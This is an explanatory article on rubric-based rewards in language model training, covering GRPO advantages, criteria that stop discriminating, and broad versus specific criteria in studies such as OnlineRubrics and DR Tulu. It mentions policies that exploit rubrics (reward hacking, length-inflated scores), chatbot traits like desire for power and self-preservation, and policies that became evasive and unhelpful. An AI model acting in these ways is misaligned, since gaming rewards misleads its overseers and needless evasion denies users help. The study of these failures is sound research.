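# Evaluation rubrics that change during training: how specific they start, how they drift and whether they generalise

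## How a rubric becomes a training reward

In language model training, a rubric is a list of written criteria, usually weighted, that a second model uses to score each answer. The score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the model being trained writes answers and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Many developers use a static rubric, which they write before training and leave unchanged. Others use an evolving rubric, adding, removing or rewriting criteria during training. Evolving rubrics often start out broad or incomplete, on the theory that the model's answers will show what is missing. Researchers have tested this theory mostly in 2025 and 2026, and mostly on small models scored by other models.

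Reinforcement learning is simplest where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or code that has tests. Medical advice and research reports have no answer key. For such tasks, according to *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics, developers have used reward models (networks that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and output one number) or asked a language model for an overall mark. Both methods give a number without a reason. A developer who sees 6 out of 10 cannot tell whether the answer lost marks for a wrong dose or for rambling, and so cannot correct the standard if it is at fault. The rubric, a tool from educational assessment, puts the standard in writing. It also gives partial credit, so an answer that meets three of five criteria earns more than an answer that meets one. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues stress this property in *Rubric-Grounded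 Reinforcement Learning*.

### From fixed principles to a rubric for each prompt

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wrote down about ten principles for harmless behaviour. A model picked the better of two answers to the same prompt according to one of these principles. A preference model trained on these choices then supplied the reward. The principles were the same for every prompt and stayed fixed during training.

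*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave each prompt its own rubric. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for roughly 40,000 medical and science questions. They could see a reference answer for each question and wrote an average of 7.5 criteria. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. Its rubric awards 5 points for the right dosing formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, 4 for explaining why the first dose corrects only part of the deficit, and fewer points for things like showing the calculation.

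Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on these rubrics. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the trained model scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained on a plain 1-to-10 mark. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers both in training and in this test, so some of the gain may come from fitting that judge's quirks. This concern applies much less to GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, where the relative gain was up to 7 per cent.

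### One training step

The language model being trained is called the policy, and each answer sampled from it is a rollout. At each training step, the policy writes a group of rollouts for a prompt. Gunjal and colleagues used 16 rollouts per prompt, and many later experiments used eight. The policy normally sees the prompt but not the rubric. A separate model, the judge, reads each rollout alongside the rubric and decides whether it meets each criterion. With 16 rollouts and seven or eight criteria, the judge gives about 120 verdicts per prompt.

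The verdicts then have to become one number per rollout. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a formula that, for rollout *i*, amounts to

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, e_{ij}}{\sum_{j:\, w_j > 0} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion *j*, and $e_{ij}$ is 1 if the rollout meets that criterion and 0 if it does not. Some criteria describe faults and have negative weights, so meeting them lowers the score. The denominator includes only the positive weights, so the highest possible score is 1 regardless of the rubric's length.

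Some developers let the judge combine the criteria into one score. In the variant that did best for Gunjal and colleagues, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. The developer doesn't have to tune weights this way, but can't see how much each criterion counted.

The scores go to a training algorithm, very often Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. GRPO turns each score into an advantage:

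$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

The mean and standard deviation are calculated only from rollouts in the same group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an advantage therefore measures how good an answer is relative to the other answers to the same prompt. The update strongly reinforces a mediocre answer if the others are worse. It raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in rollouts with a negative one. A cap on how much one step can gain from shifting the probabilities limits the update, as does a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model.

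### A worked example

In an invented example, the prompt is "The leaves of my basil plant are turning yellow. What should I do?" The rubric awards 5 points for naming overwatering as a likely cause, 3 for telling the reader to feel the soil before watering again, and 2 for staying under 150 words. The policy writes four answers.

| Answer | Names overwatering (5) | Feel the soil (3) | Under 150 words (2) | Score | Advantage |
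|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | 0.8 | +1.18 |
| B | yes | no | yes | 0.7 | +0.78 |
| C | no | yes | no | 0.3 | −0.78 |
| D | no | no | yes | 0.2 | −1.18 |

The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.25. Answers A and B become more likely and C and D less likely, so the policy moves towards naming overwatering, which is what the weights were chosen to encourage.

About a hundred steps later, all four answers name overwatering, and nothing else has changed. The scores are now 0.8, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The heaviest criterion no longer affects the advantages, because it adds the same amount to every score and to the mean. Raising its weight from 5 to 50 would leave them unchanged. *RuACT* (2026) makes the general point that the extra weight enlarges the denominator but shrinks the differences between scores and their standard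 deviation by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The advantages now depend only on whether an answer mentions feeling the soil or keeps it short. Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies the remaining differences, so a gap of 0.1 between two scores now drives updates nearly as large as a gap of 0.6 did before.

In the final case, all four answers meet all three criteria, so every score is 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is 0. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing zero by zero. The reward no longer makes any answer more or less likely, which is called advantage collapse. The same thing happens when all four answers fail every criterion, because advantages depend only on how scores differ from the mean.

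### Why a rubric wears out

The arithmetic gives the simplest reason why a rubric that worked early in training may stop working later. Training makes the policy better at meeting the criteria, and once every rollout meets a criterion, that criterion stops contributing to the training signal. It has lost its discriminative power, the ability to distinguish between the current answers.

*DAPO* (2025) reported this pattern on problems with right and wrong answers, where the policy gets every rollout right on more and more prompts as training continues. It samples extra prompts and discards those on which all rollouts succeed or all fail. Little is lost when the prompt is a sum the policy can already solve. But an answer about basil can meet all three criteria and still be poor in some way they do not mention, and discarding the prompt removes the chance to improve it.

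Rubrics also become less able to distinguish between rollouts during training. *RARE* (2026) counted how many of the initial criteria had, at least once, given full marks to all eight rollouts. The count rose throughout training, and more steeply towards the end. In a medical training run, *RuACT* found that about 61 per cent of prompt-criterion pairs gave no signal, because all rollouts passed or all failed.

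The remedy for a collapsed group depends on which of the two problems caused it. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, sorted the collapsed groups from their training run. Every answer scored 0.8 or more in 95.5 per cent of these groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2 per cent. Nearly all the collapses in that run therefore came from rubrics that had become too easy, rather than rubrics that reject everything.

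Failure is more common at the level of single criteria, and different in kind. *RuACT* took criteria that none of eight answers from an untrained Qwen3-4B had met. Fresh answers to the same prompts met them 1 per cent of the time, but 91 per cent of the time once the prompt stated the criterion. The model could usually meet these criteria but rarely did so unprompted, so sharper criteria would not help.

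Even a group in which every answer passes does not always need new criteria, because the four answers about basil, for example, might be near-copies of one another. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how much the answers in a collapsed group differ in wording and meaning, and attribute the collapse to the rubric only if they do differ. *RuACT* gives a rough idea of how often answers that all pass still differ. A second judge, which had not seen the earlier verdicts, marked the answers on a scale from 0 to 1, and its marks varied for 71 per cent of the criteria that all eight answers had passed. Any difference counts, including noise in the judge's marks, but the figure was 29 per cent for criteria that all eight answers had failed, so noise is unlikely to account for all of the variation.

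### Two meanings of "specific"

When a criterion no longer distinguishes between answers, the obvious remedy is a more specific one. A criterion can be specific in scope or in concreteness, and the two vary independently. Scope is the number of prompts it applies to, from all of them down to one. Concreteness is how little it leaves to interpretation.

| | Leaves much to interpretation | Leaves little to interpretation |
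|---|---|---|
| **Fits any prompt** | Is concise and to the point | Uses a bullet-point list |
| **Fits one prompt** | Analyses the chemical properties of boric acid and the solvents | Gives the area as 144 square units |

Gunjal and colleagues applied the criterion about concision and three others to every prompt in a comparison run, which did worse than the runs with a separate rubric for each prompt. The criterion about bullet points comes from the authoring guidelines of the benchmark *GIM* (2026), which recommend it over requiring that the answer be "clearly formatted". The boric acid criterion belongs to a question about solubility in *Rubrics as Rewards*. It is useless for any other question, yet two careful judges could disagree about whether an answer meets it. The figure of 144 comes from a rubric that Chen and colleagues reproduce, and is the largest possible area of a rectangle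 with a perimeter of 48.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes the scope of a rubric formally. It treats a constitution as a probability distribution over criteria before anyone has seen a prompt. Conditioning that distribution on a field such as medicine gives a rubric for the field, and conditioning it on a single question gives a rubric for that question.

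Writing concrete criteria takes skill. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) counts a criterion as too vague if it relies on subjective words without an anchor, such as a checklist, a word limit, an example or a rule for deciding. Its example of a vague criterion awards 10 points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed". *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) adds that a criterion should include the answer. For example, "Mentions the capital city of Canada" should name Ottawa so that the judge doesn't have to supply it. This matters more when the judge is a small model.

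In practice, the two properties don't always change together. Chen and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics and examined its criteria for 100 fixed prompts. Between step 50 and step 700, the share of criteria that contained a concrete expected value rose from 10 to 18 per cent. The share that mentioned things from the prompt, a crude measure of scope, rose from 38 per cent to a peak of 44, then fell to 40.

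### Three ways to change a rubric during training

Most methods keep the scoring formula fixed, as *EvoRS* (2026) observes, and change only the criteria that go into it.

Developers can add or remove criteria. Rezaei and colleagues show a model pairs of answers, one from the current policy and one from an earlier or original version, and ask it to turn the differences into new criteria. They add these to the existing list before updating the policy. The training code of DR Tulu, a research agent, also removes criteria. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026), it prunes them by how much their past scores have varied. This test can miss criteria that cancel each other out. In one case the list held two criteria and a word-for-word copy of each with the opposite sign, and all four could pass the test because their scores varied.

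*RuACT* adds criteria more conservatively. In the basil example, the overwatering criterion, which all four answers now meet, keeps half of its 5 points. The other half goes to a finer criterion under the same heading, such as whether the answer explains how wet soil deprives roots of air, so overwatering still counts for 5 points in total. If two of the four answers explain this, the scores become 1 and 0.75, the advantages become +1 and −1, and the policy can learn from the answers again.

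A second possibility is to train the rubric generator, the model that writes the criteria. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) rewards the generator for the share of its criteria that both separate the current rollouts and correlate with correct final answers, so the method needs tasks with known correct answers. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the generator and the policy together within each training step. Here no list persists from one step to the next, and a criterion can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it.

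The remaining option is to revise the wording between rounds. *RARE* rewrites a rubric shared by many prompts, using evidence from the last three training steps, and applies the new version from the next step on. Human graders do something similar when they reword a criterion after reading a batch of answers. Rewording can cause semantic drift, a change in what the criterion rewards in practice.

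*RubricArmor* (2026) searches for bad answers that a rubric fails to catch and repairs the rubric before training, rather than changing it during training. The paper acknowledges that a policy can exploit a fixed rubric, raising its score without giving better answers, but notes that evolving rubrics respond only to behaviour the policy has already produced.

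## Should the first criteria be broad or specific?

Whoever writes an evolving rubric must decide how specific to make the first criteria before the policy has written any answers. They could start with a principle like "do what's best for humanity", which applies to every prompt and leaves nearly everything to interpretation, or with a list of ten or twenty concrete criteria for each prompt. These first criteria can last for the whole of training. Rezaei and colleagues add criteria along the way but never remove the original ones, and *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) also keeps its original criteria to the end.

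### What an author cannot foresee

The main argument for starting broad is that nobody can list in advance everything that makes an answer good or bad. Rezaei and colleagues give a chemistry example in which the prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric's only criterion awards 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention it and get full marks. One also states that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues consider a useful addition. The other adds a detail about how calcium carbonate behaves in acid, which they consider accurate but irrelevant. Whoever wrote the rubric could hardly have predicted either remark, though both are easy to notice once the answers are written.

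Lawmakers have the same difficulty. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) draws on the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who thought that anyone making rules for the future is handicapped by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". Hart's example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The lawmaker may never have thought of mobility scooters, which is ignorance of fact. The lawmaker may also never have decided whether a quiet park matters more than an accessible one. This is indeterminacy of aim, and careful drafting cannot fix it because there is no settled aim to express. People who grade model answers also often work out what they want only as they read.

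Contracts have gaps for similar reasons. Almost all contracts are what economists call incomplete, meaning that they do not state what each party must do in every circumstance. For example, the parties may agree that a supplier will make "reasonable efforts" and leave the details to later negotiation or a court.

Specific criteria can also do harm early on, because they may be wrong. The basil rubric described earlier gives half its points for naming overwatering. Yellow leaves can also come from a lack of nitrogen, so for some plants the criterion rewards the wrong diagnosis, and the policy soon learns to blame overwatering every time. A broader criterion, such as "Names a likely cause and explains why", would have accepted either diagnosis. If the method only adds criteria, the mistake stays in the rubric, and later criteria can at best outweigh it.

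### One principle against a list of traits

A broad principle may also cover cases that no list mentions. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested this at Anthropic in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*. They used Constitutional AI, so their preference models learned from another model's choices between pairs of answers.

One set of principles targeted five traits that a chatbot might express, with four principles for each: a desire for power, a desire for self-preservation, a desire to copy itself, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. For the other set, Kundu and colleagues wrote nine versions of the question "which answer is better for humanity?" and drew one at random for each comparison. People often describe this second set as a single principle.

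In their cleanest test, Kundu and colleagues trained two preference models on the same questions and the same pairs of answers, so only the principles differed. They then gave both models nine sets of about 1,000 questions, with a harmless and a risky answer to each question, and counted how often the harmless one scored higher. The model trained with targeted principles did slightly better on average. The model trained with the general principle came close on some traits but did poorly on insistence on an identity, where it favoured the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is only loosely connected to the good of humanity.

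The ranking reversed on questions that neither set of principles targeted. The general principle did better on 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had all agreed on the more harmless one, and on 438 pairs that tested helpfulness and honesty as well as harmlessness. This is good evidence that a broad principle can cover behaviour that a list leaves out. The list generalised too, since the model that learned from the five traits also marked down expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, which were not on the list.

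The general principle worked well on the trait questions only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, the largest of the five sizes tested. The model that applied the principle to each pair was the same size in every run, so the threshold applies to the model learning from those verdicts. The targeted principles also worked much better at the largest size, but with them a 52-billion-parameter model could handle the simpler traits. Models of a given size have improved so much since 2023 that the 175-billion threshold means little now.

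Kundu and colleagues also trained policies with the general principle, which concerns the good of humanity. When they combined it with human judgements of helpfulness, crowdworkers found the policy about as helpful as one trained with a conventional constitution, and nearly as harmless. Without those judgements, the principle did not stop the policy from becoming evasive and unhelpful after about 250 steps of improvement.

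### OpenAI's shorter rulebook

OpenAI has moved some way towards general principles. On 29 October 2026 it reorganised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, one aim is to help models apply human values in unfamiliar situations.

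OpenAI also retired most of the document's detailed guidance on style. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports the company's reasoning that the form of an answer should suit the user's preferences, language and culture, which are best judged from the user's own feedback and context. This is a version of the argument from ignorance, because someone who writes a style rule for every user has less information about a particular user than the model will have during the conversation.

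The revision did not make everything broader. Infobae reports that OpenAI kept a firm requirement to treat questions objectively, and added guidance on using context and memory and on supporting human oversight. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the document still consists of principles and rules of action, with its absolute prohibitions unchanged. thezvi also objects that the "style guidance" OpenAI cut back included "love humanity" and "be curious", which are both very broad instructions.

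The Model Spec is not a rubric, and its revision shows only what OpenAI expects to work. CNA reports that current models do not fully reflect the new text and that OpenAI is still exploring ways to train them on it.

### What a vague criterion leaves to the judge

The main argument against broad criteria is that the judge model has to interpret whatever the author leaves undefined, using assumptions from its training. Kundu and colleagues call this a "potentially huge problem" with their own method. They expect a model's interpretation of what is good for humanity to depend on its training data in some complicated way, and to vary with culture, language and era.

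Kundu and colleagues asked their trained policies whether they would make various statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality, and the policies answered "no" to nearly all of them. One declined to agree that "we should welcome immigrants", explaining that an AI system should not express opinions on such issues. Some developers would welcome this neutrality, but a reader of the principle could not have predicted it, because none of the nine versions mentions political opinions.

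Using a model as the judge can make such assumptions harder to notice. Caputo observes that human reviewers interpret the same word differently, while a single model is likely to apply the word's core meaning fairly consistently and perhaps neglect less common ones. Disagreement among human reviewers reveals that a criterion is vague. A model that gives the same verdict every time may only be repeating a questionable interpretation, which a consistency test would not detect.

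A broad criterion such as "is helpful to the user" can support a high mark for almost any answer. Broad legal principles have the same problem. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation by appealing to the public welfare, which can support almost any ruling. Caputo recounts the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's criticism that Holmes reasoned from so general a principle without checking it against narrower ones that could also explain the earlier cases.

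Concrete wording reduces this freedom but cannot eliminate it. Hart thought that every rule in ordinary language has a core of clear cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and that rules for interpreting rules have the same problem. Caputo therefore treats vagueness as a problem for all written principles, including specific ones. For example, the medical rubric described earlier has the criterion "recommends about 150 milliequivalents", but the judge must still decide whether 130 is close enough.

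### How much missing criteria can cost

Rezaei and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for making a rubric more complete. It puts a ceiling on the damage that missing criteria can do. Suppose that the true quality of an answer, $U$, is a weighted sum over a complete list of criteria. The reward, $R$, is the same sum over only those criteria that are in the rubric. The difference, $Y$, comes from the missing ones:

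$$Y = U - R = \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} w_j f_j$$

As before, $w_j$ is a criterion's weight, and $f_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Training changes the policy's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in the direction of a gradient. In its simplest form, the gradient is

$$g_R = \mathbb{E}[\,s\,R\,], \qquad s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(o \mid x)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $o$ to prompt $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and answers. The vector $s$, called the score function, points in the direction that would make the answer more likely. It is unrelated to the rubric's scores. The gradient averages these directions, giving more weight to answers with higher rewards. If training could use true quality, the gradient would be $g_U = \mathbb{E}[\,s\,U\,]$, so the error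 from using the rubric is $\mathbb{E}[\,s\,Y\,]$.

The proof begins with the fact that the average of $s$ is zero. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1, so making some answers more likely must make others less likely. Subtracting a constant from $Y$ therefore leaves the error unchanged, and a convenient constant is the mean of $Y$:

$$g_U - g_R = \mathbb{E}\big[\,s\,(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y])\,\big]$$

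By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is no larger than the product of the two factors' root mean square sizes. For the second factor, that size is the standard deviation of $Y$:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}\ \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Finally, the variance of $Y$ is at most the mean of $Y^2$. Since each $f_j$ is either 0 or 1, $Y$ can never be further from zero than the total weight of the missing criteria, ignoring signs. This gives the result, which is Proposition 1 in the paper:

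$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}\ \sum_{j\ \text{missing}} |w_j|$$

The published proof uses equals signs in this last stage where it should use "at most", but the conclusion holds. If the missing criteria are worth 4 points and the author adds one worth 3, the ceiling falls by three quarters.

The intermediate inequality, which includes the variance, is more informative than the final one. The average of $s$ is zero for each prompt separately, so only the variation in $Y$ among answers to the same prompt matters. A missing criterion does no harm while the policy's answers to a prompt all meet it or all fail it. The overwatering criterion became irrelevant for the same reason once every answer about basil met it. A rubric can therefore omit a criterion until the answers begin to differ on it, which is an argument for starting with an incomplete rubric and adding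 to it.

### Where the proposition stops helping

The proposition assumes that quality is a sum of independent points, which is often untrue. For example, a fatal dose in a medical answer cancels the value of a clear explanation, and fixed weights cannot express that exactly. The proposition also covers only a plain gradient, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores and limits the size of each update.

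It also assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there. A wrongly added criterion causes an error just as a missing one does, in proportion to its weight. In the limewater example, the remark that the test is specific to carbon dioxide is false, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A new criterion rewarding that remark would have taught the policy to repeat the mistake.

Wrong weights and wrong verdicts cause errors too. The proof extends to all of these cases. Let $\hat w_j$ be the weight of a criterion in the rubric, or zero if it is absent, and let $w_j$ be its true weight, or zero if it should be absent. Let $\varepsilon_j$ be the share of answers for which the judge gives the wrong verdict on that criterion. The ceiling becomes

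$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert s\rVert^2}\ \Big(\sum_j |w_j - \hat w_j| + \sum_j |\hat w_j|\sqrt{\varepsilon_j}\Big)$$

The first sum covers missing criteria, mistaken criteria and wrong weights, and the second covers wrong verdicts. A 5-point criterion that the judge gets wrong 10 per cent of the time can add as much as 1.6 to the second sum, more than leaving out a 1-point criterion adds to the first. A single broad criterion such as "gives good advice" may leave nothing out, which would make the first sum zero, but the judge will often apply it wrongly. Specific criteria are easier to apply, but a list of them is likely to have gaps. The mathematics does not show which error is larger.

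Judges often give wrong verdicts even when the criteria are concrete. Rezaei and colleagues compared several judges with human graders, using criteria that people had written to be objective. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.5 is guessing, the judges averaged 0.81 on everyday prompts and 0.77 on expert ones.

Lowering the ceiling also does not guarantee a smaller error. Suppose a rubric lacks two criteria, one that awards 3 points for giving an example and one that deducts 3 points for padding. If the policy's answers always have either both features or neither, the two contributions cancel, and leaving out both criteria does no harm. Adding only the first would halve the ceiling, from 6 to 3, but it would create an error, because rewarding examples would also encourage padding.

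### Two comparisons in training

Shao and colleagues compared different kinds of starting rubric for DR Tulu, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from example reports for 500 steps with each kind, adding no criteria during training. The prompts were all scientific questions. The table gives the scores on four benchmarks: HealthBench; SQAv2 and ResearchQA, which test research questions; and DeepResearchBench, which covers general topics.

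| Criteria during training | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 | 54.7 |
| One general rubric | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 | 54.8 |
| Prompt-specific, written without search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 | 55.6 |
| Prompt-specific, written after a search | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

Shao and colleagues write that the general rubric underperformed the starting model. The two have practically equal average scores, but the general rubric lowered the score on three of the four benchmarks. Prompt-specific criteria raised the average by 0.8 points over the general rubric, and having the model that wrote them look up the subject first added 1.1 points. The writing model's knowledge of the subject seems to have mattered at least as much as how specific the criteria were.

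These differences are small, and the table has no margins of error. Nearly all the improvement came from SQAv2, which tests scientific literature and so most resembles the training prompts. On the other three benchmarks, every trained model averaged below the starting model's 48.5. The model trained with the best specific criteria came closest at 48.0, while the other two averaged 46.2 and 46.3. The "general rubric" was only a short prompt asking a judge to score the answer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of broad criteria from the effect of having no real list of criteria.

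A study of mental health chatbots, *Domain-Specific Constitutional AI*, found a larger difference. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a sample of 5,000 rows of clinical conversations. Each copy had four principles on the same four subjects, but one set was vaguer. One of the vaguer principles was "Ensure access to critical resources", while the more specific version required relevant crisis resources and named 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline. Each model used its principles to criticise and revise its own answers, and then to choose between pairs of its answers.

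Trained evaluators scored the models' answers to 100 queries out of 50, using five clinical guidelines. The original model scored 13.7, the model with vague principles scored 18.3, and the model with specific principles scored 24.1. An untrained model three times the size scored 19.9.

Part of this advantage comes from overlap between the principles and the test, since one of the test's five guidelines is about providing crisis resources. But that guideline accounts for only 1.3 points of the 5.8-point gap between the vague and specific versions, and scores on the other four each improved by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Lyu and colleagues also trained a version in which only the principles on professional help and crisis resources were vague. It scored 19.5, so most of the benefit depended on those two principles.

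The result is good evidence for using specific criteria when experts already know what an answer must contain, as they do for a person in crisis. It is weaker evidence for tasks where nobody knows this in advance. The judge was also a very small model grading its own answers, and it may have been poor at working out what "critical resources" meant in practice. A more capable judge could probably have supplied the lifeline number itself, so spelling it out would have helped less.

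### Broad at first or broad throughout

All of these experiments used fixed criteria throughout training, so they test what happens when a criterion starts broad and stays broad. The argument for an evolving rubric is that a criterion can start broad and become more specific once there are answers to learn from.

Courts have long made broad rules more specific by deciding cases. If a law bans vehicles from a park, for example, a court may later have to decide whether a mobility scooter counts. The court gives its reasons, later courts follow them, and the meaning of "vehicle" gradually becomes more definite. Caputo proposes something similar for AI. People would choose a principle such as fairness, a model would generate cases that test its limits, and people would decide each case and explain why. Their decisions would then guide the model in new situations. Caputo leaves testing this proposal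 to future experiments.

Refining criteria in this way would address objections from both sides, because the author does not have to foresee the answers and the interpretation ends up in writing, where others can question it. But until the criteria are refined, the policy learns from the judge's unwritten interpretation, and the refined wording may preserve that interpretation instead of what the author intended.

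A direct test would need at least four training runs, one for each combination of broad or specific starting criteria and fixed or evolving rubrics. None of the studies described here made that comparison. The best-known evolving rubrics started out specific. Rezaei and colleagues began with criteria that people had written for each prompt, on average 10 for everyday prompts and 18 for expert ones. Shao and colleagues began most of their prompts with criteria that a model had written after searching the web. Both studies therefore tested whether adding criteria improves an already specific rubric.

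## Adding criteria found in the model's own answers

A policy writes thousands of answers during training, and reading them is an easy way to find criteria that a rubric is missing. Rezaei and colleagues do this with OnlineRubrics, and Shao and colleagues do it with Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics (RLER), which they used to train DR Tulu. In both methods, a rubric generator reads recent answers and writes criteria for differences between them that the existing rubric doesn't cover. The methods differ mainly in what the generator reads and how long a new criterion lasts.

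### Comparing answers in pairs

OnlineRubrics starts from a rubric for each prompt, which people wrote in the main experiments. At every training step, it does the following for each prompt in the batch:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a control model writes another eight. The control is either the original model or the policy from the previous step.
2. The rubric generator, OpenAI's o3-mini, reads one answer from each model alongside the existing rubric. It lists the differences between the two answers, then turns those the rubric does not cover into new criteria with weights. It repeats this for all eight pairs.
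3. A model merges new criteria that overlap and combines their weights, which leaves about eight.
4. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scores the policy's answers against the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy.

Rezaei and colleagues compare answers in pairs because they found that models identify new criteria more easily that way than from single answers. They instruct the generator to base every new criterion on something in one of the two answers, and never to add requirements from its own knowledge. Weights must be positive, so the generator has to phrase a fault as something to avoid, such as "avoids switching languages". It must also look for reward hacking, where an answer satisfies the wording of the rubric but not its intent. If it finds nothing worth adding, it returns an empty list.

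In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty at every step, so each new criterion affects only one update. When the same prompt comes up again, the generator starts again from the human rubric. Training went through the prompts three times, so each prompt had three chances to gain new criteria.

### How a new criterion breaks a tie

In the earlier limewater example, both answers meet the rubric's only criterion, so each scores 9 out of 9 and both advantages are zero. Suppose the generator now adds a 3-point criterion for stating that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and only one answer states this.

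| What the answer adds | Score before | Score after | Advantage after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reaction is specific to carbon dioxide | 9/9 = 1 | 12/12 = 1 | +1 |
| Calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acid | 9/9 = 1 | 9/12 = 0.75 | −1 |

The weight of 3 is invented, but any positive weight would give the same advantages. With a weight of 1, the scores would be 1 and 0.9, and dividing by the smaller standard deviation would still give +1 and −1. When answers tie on everything else, a new criterion decides which of them the update favours, however small its weight. A mistaken criterion therefore has the most influence on tied groups, which most need new criteria.

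This criterion rewards the false claim noted earlier. Sulphur dioxide forms calcium sulphite in limewater, which looks as milky as the calcium carbonate formed by carbon dioxide, according to KnowledgeBoat's page of school chemistry answers, *Give a reason why carbon dioxide and sulphur dioxide cannot be distinguished*. A chemist needs a second test to tell the gases apart, such as potassium dichromate paper, which turns green in sulphur dioxide but not in carbon dioxide, according to the tutoring site Vedantu.

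The remark about acid has some bearing on the test, although Rezaei and colleagues consider it irrelevant. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Aqueous Equilibrium and Precipitation Reactions*, the white solid dissolves again if there is enough carbon dioxide, so someone who bubbles the gas for too long may see the milkiness disappear. The solubility of calcium carbonate helps explain why. The new criterion would therefore move the policy towards a false statement and away from a true and possibly useful one.

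Rezaei and colleagues made up this example to explain their method, so it does not show how often o3-mini makes such mistakes. But the mistake is easy to make, since a model could pick up the same claim from teaching resources such as STEM Learning's *Another Precipitate*. The ban on outside knowledge stops the generator from inventing requirements, but it also makes the mistake harder to correct, because the generator cannot add a criterion such as "explains how to rule out sulphur dioxide" unless one of the two answers already mentions the subject.

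### Gains over a static rubric

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on 1,500 everyday prompts and on 1,864 problems in physics, chemistry, biology and mathematics. They tested the models trained on everyday prompts on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where a judge picks the better of two answers, and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key. The table also includes two simpler ways of adding to the human rubrics. One adds the same fixed criteria to every prompt, and the other draws new criteria from single answers instead of pairs.

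| Criteria during training | AlpacaEval win rate | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Static human rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Human rubrics plus universal criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| OnlineRubrics, control is the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
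| OnlineRubrics, control is the previous step | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

The biggest improvement is on AlpacaEval, from 46.4 to 55.0, but much of it seems to come from longer answers. Judges tend to prefer these, so AlpacaEval also reports a win rate that corrects for length. On the corrected measure, the gain is 2.4 points, or 3.5 when the control is the original model. The static rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but did not raise the corrected one.

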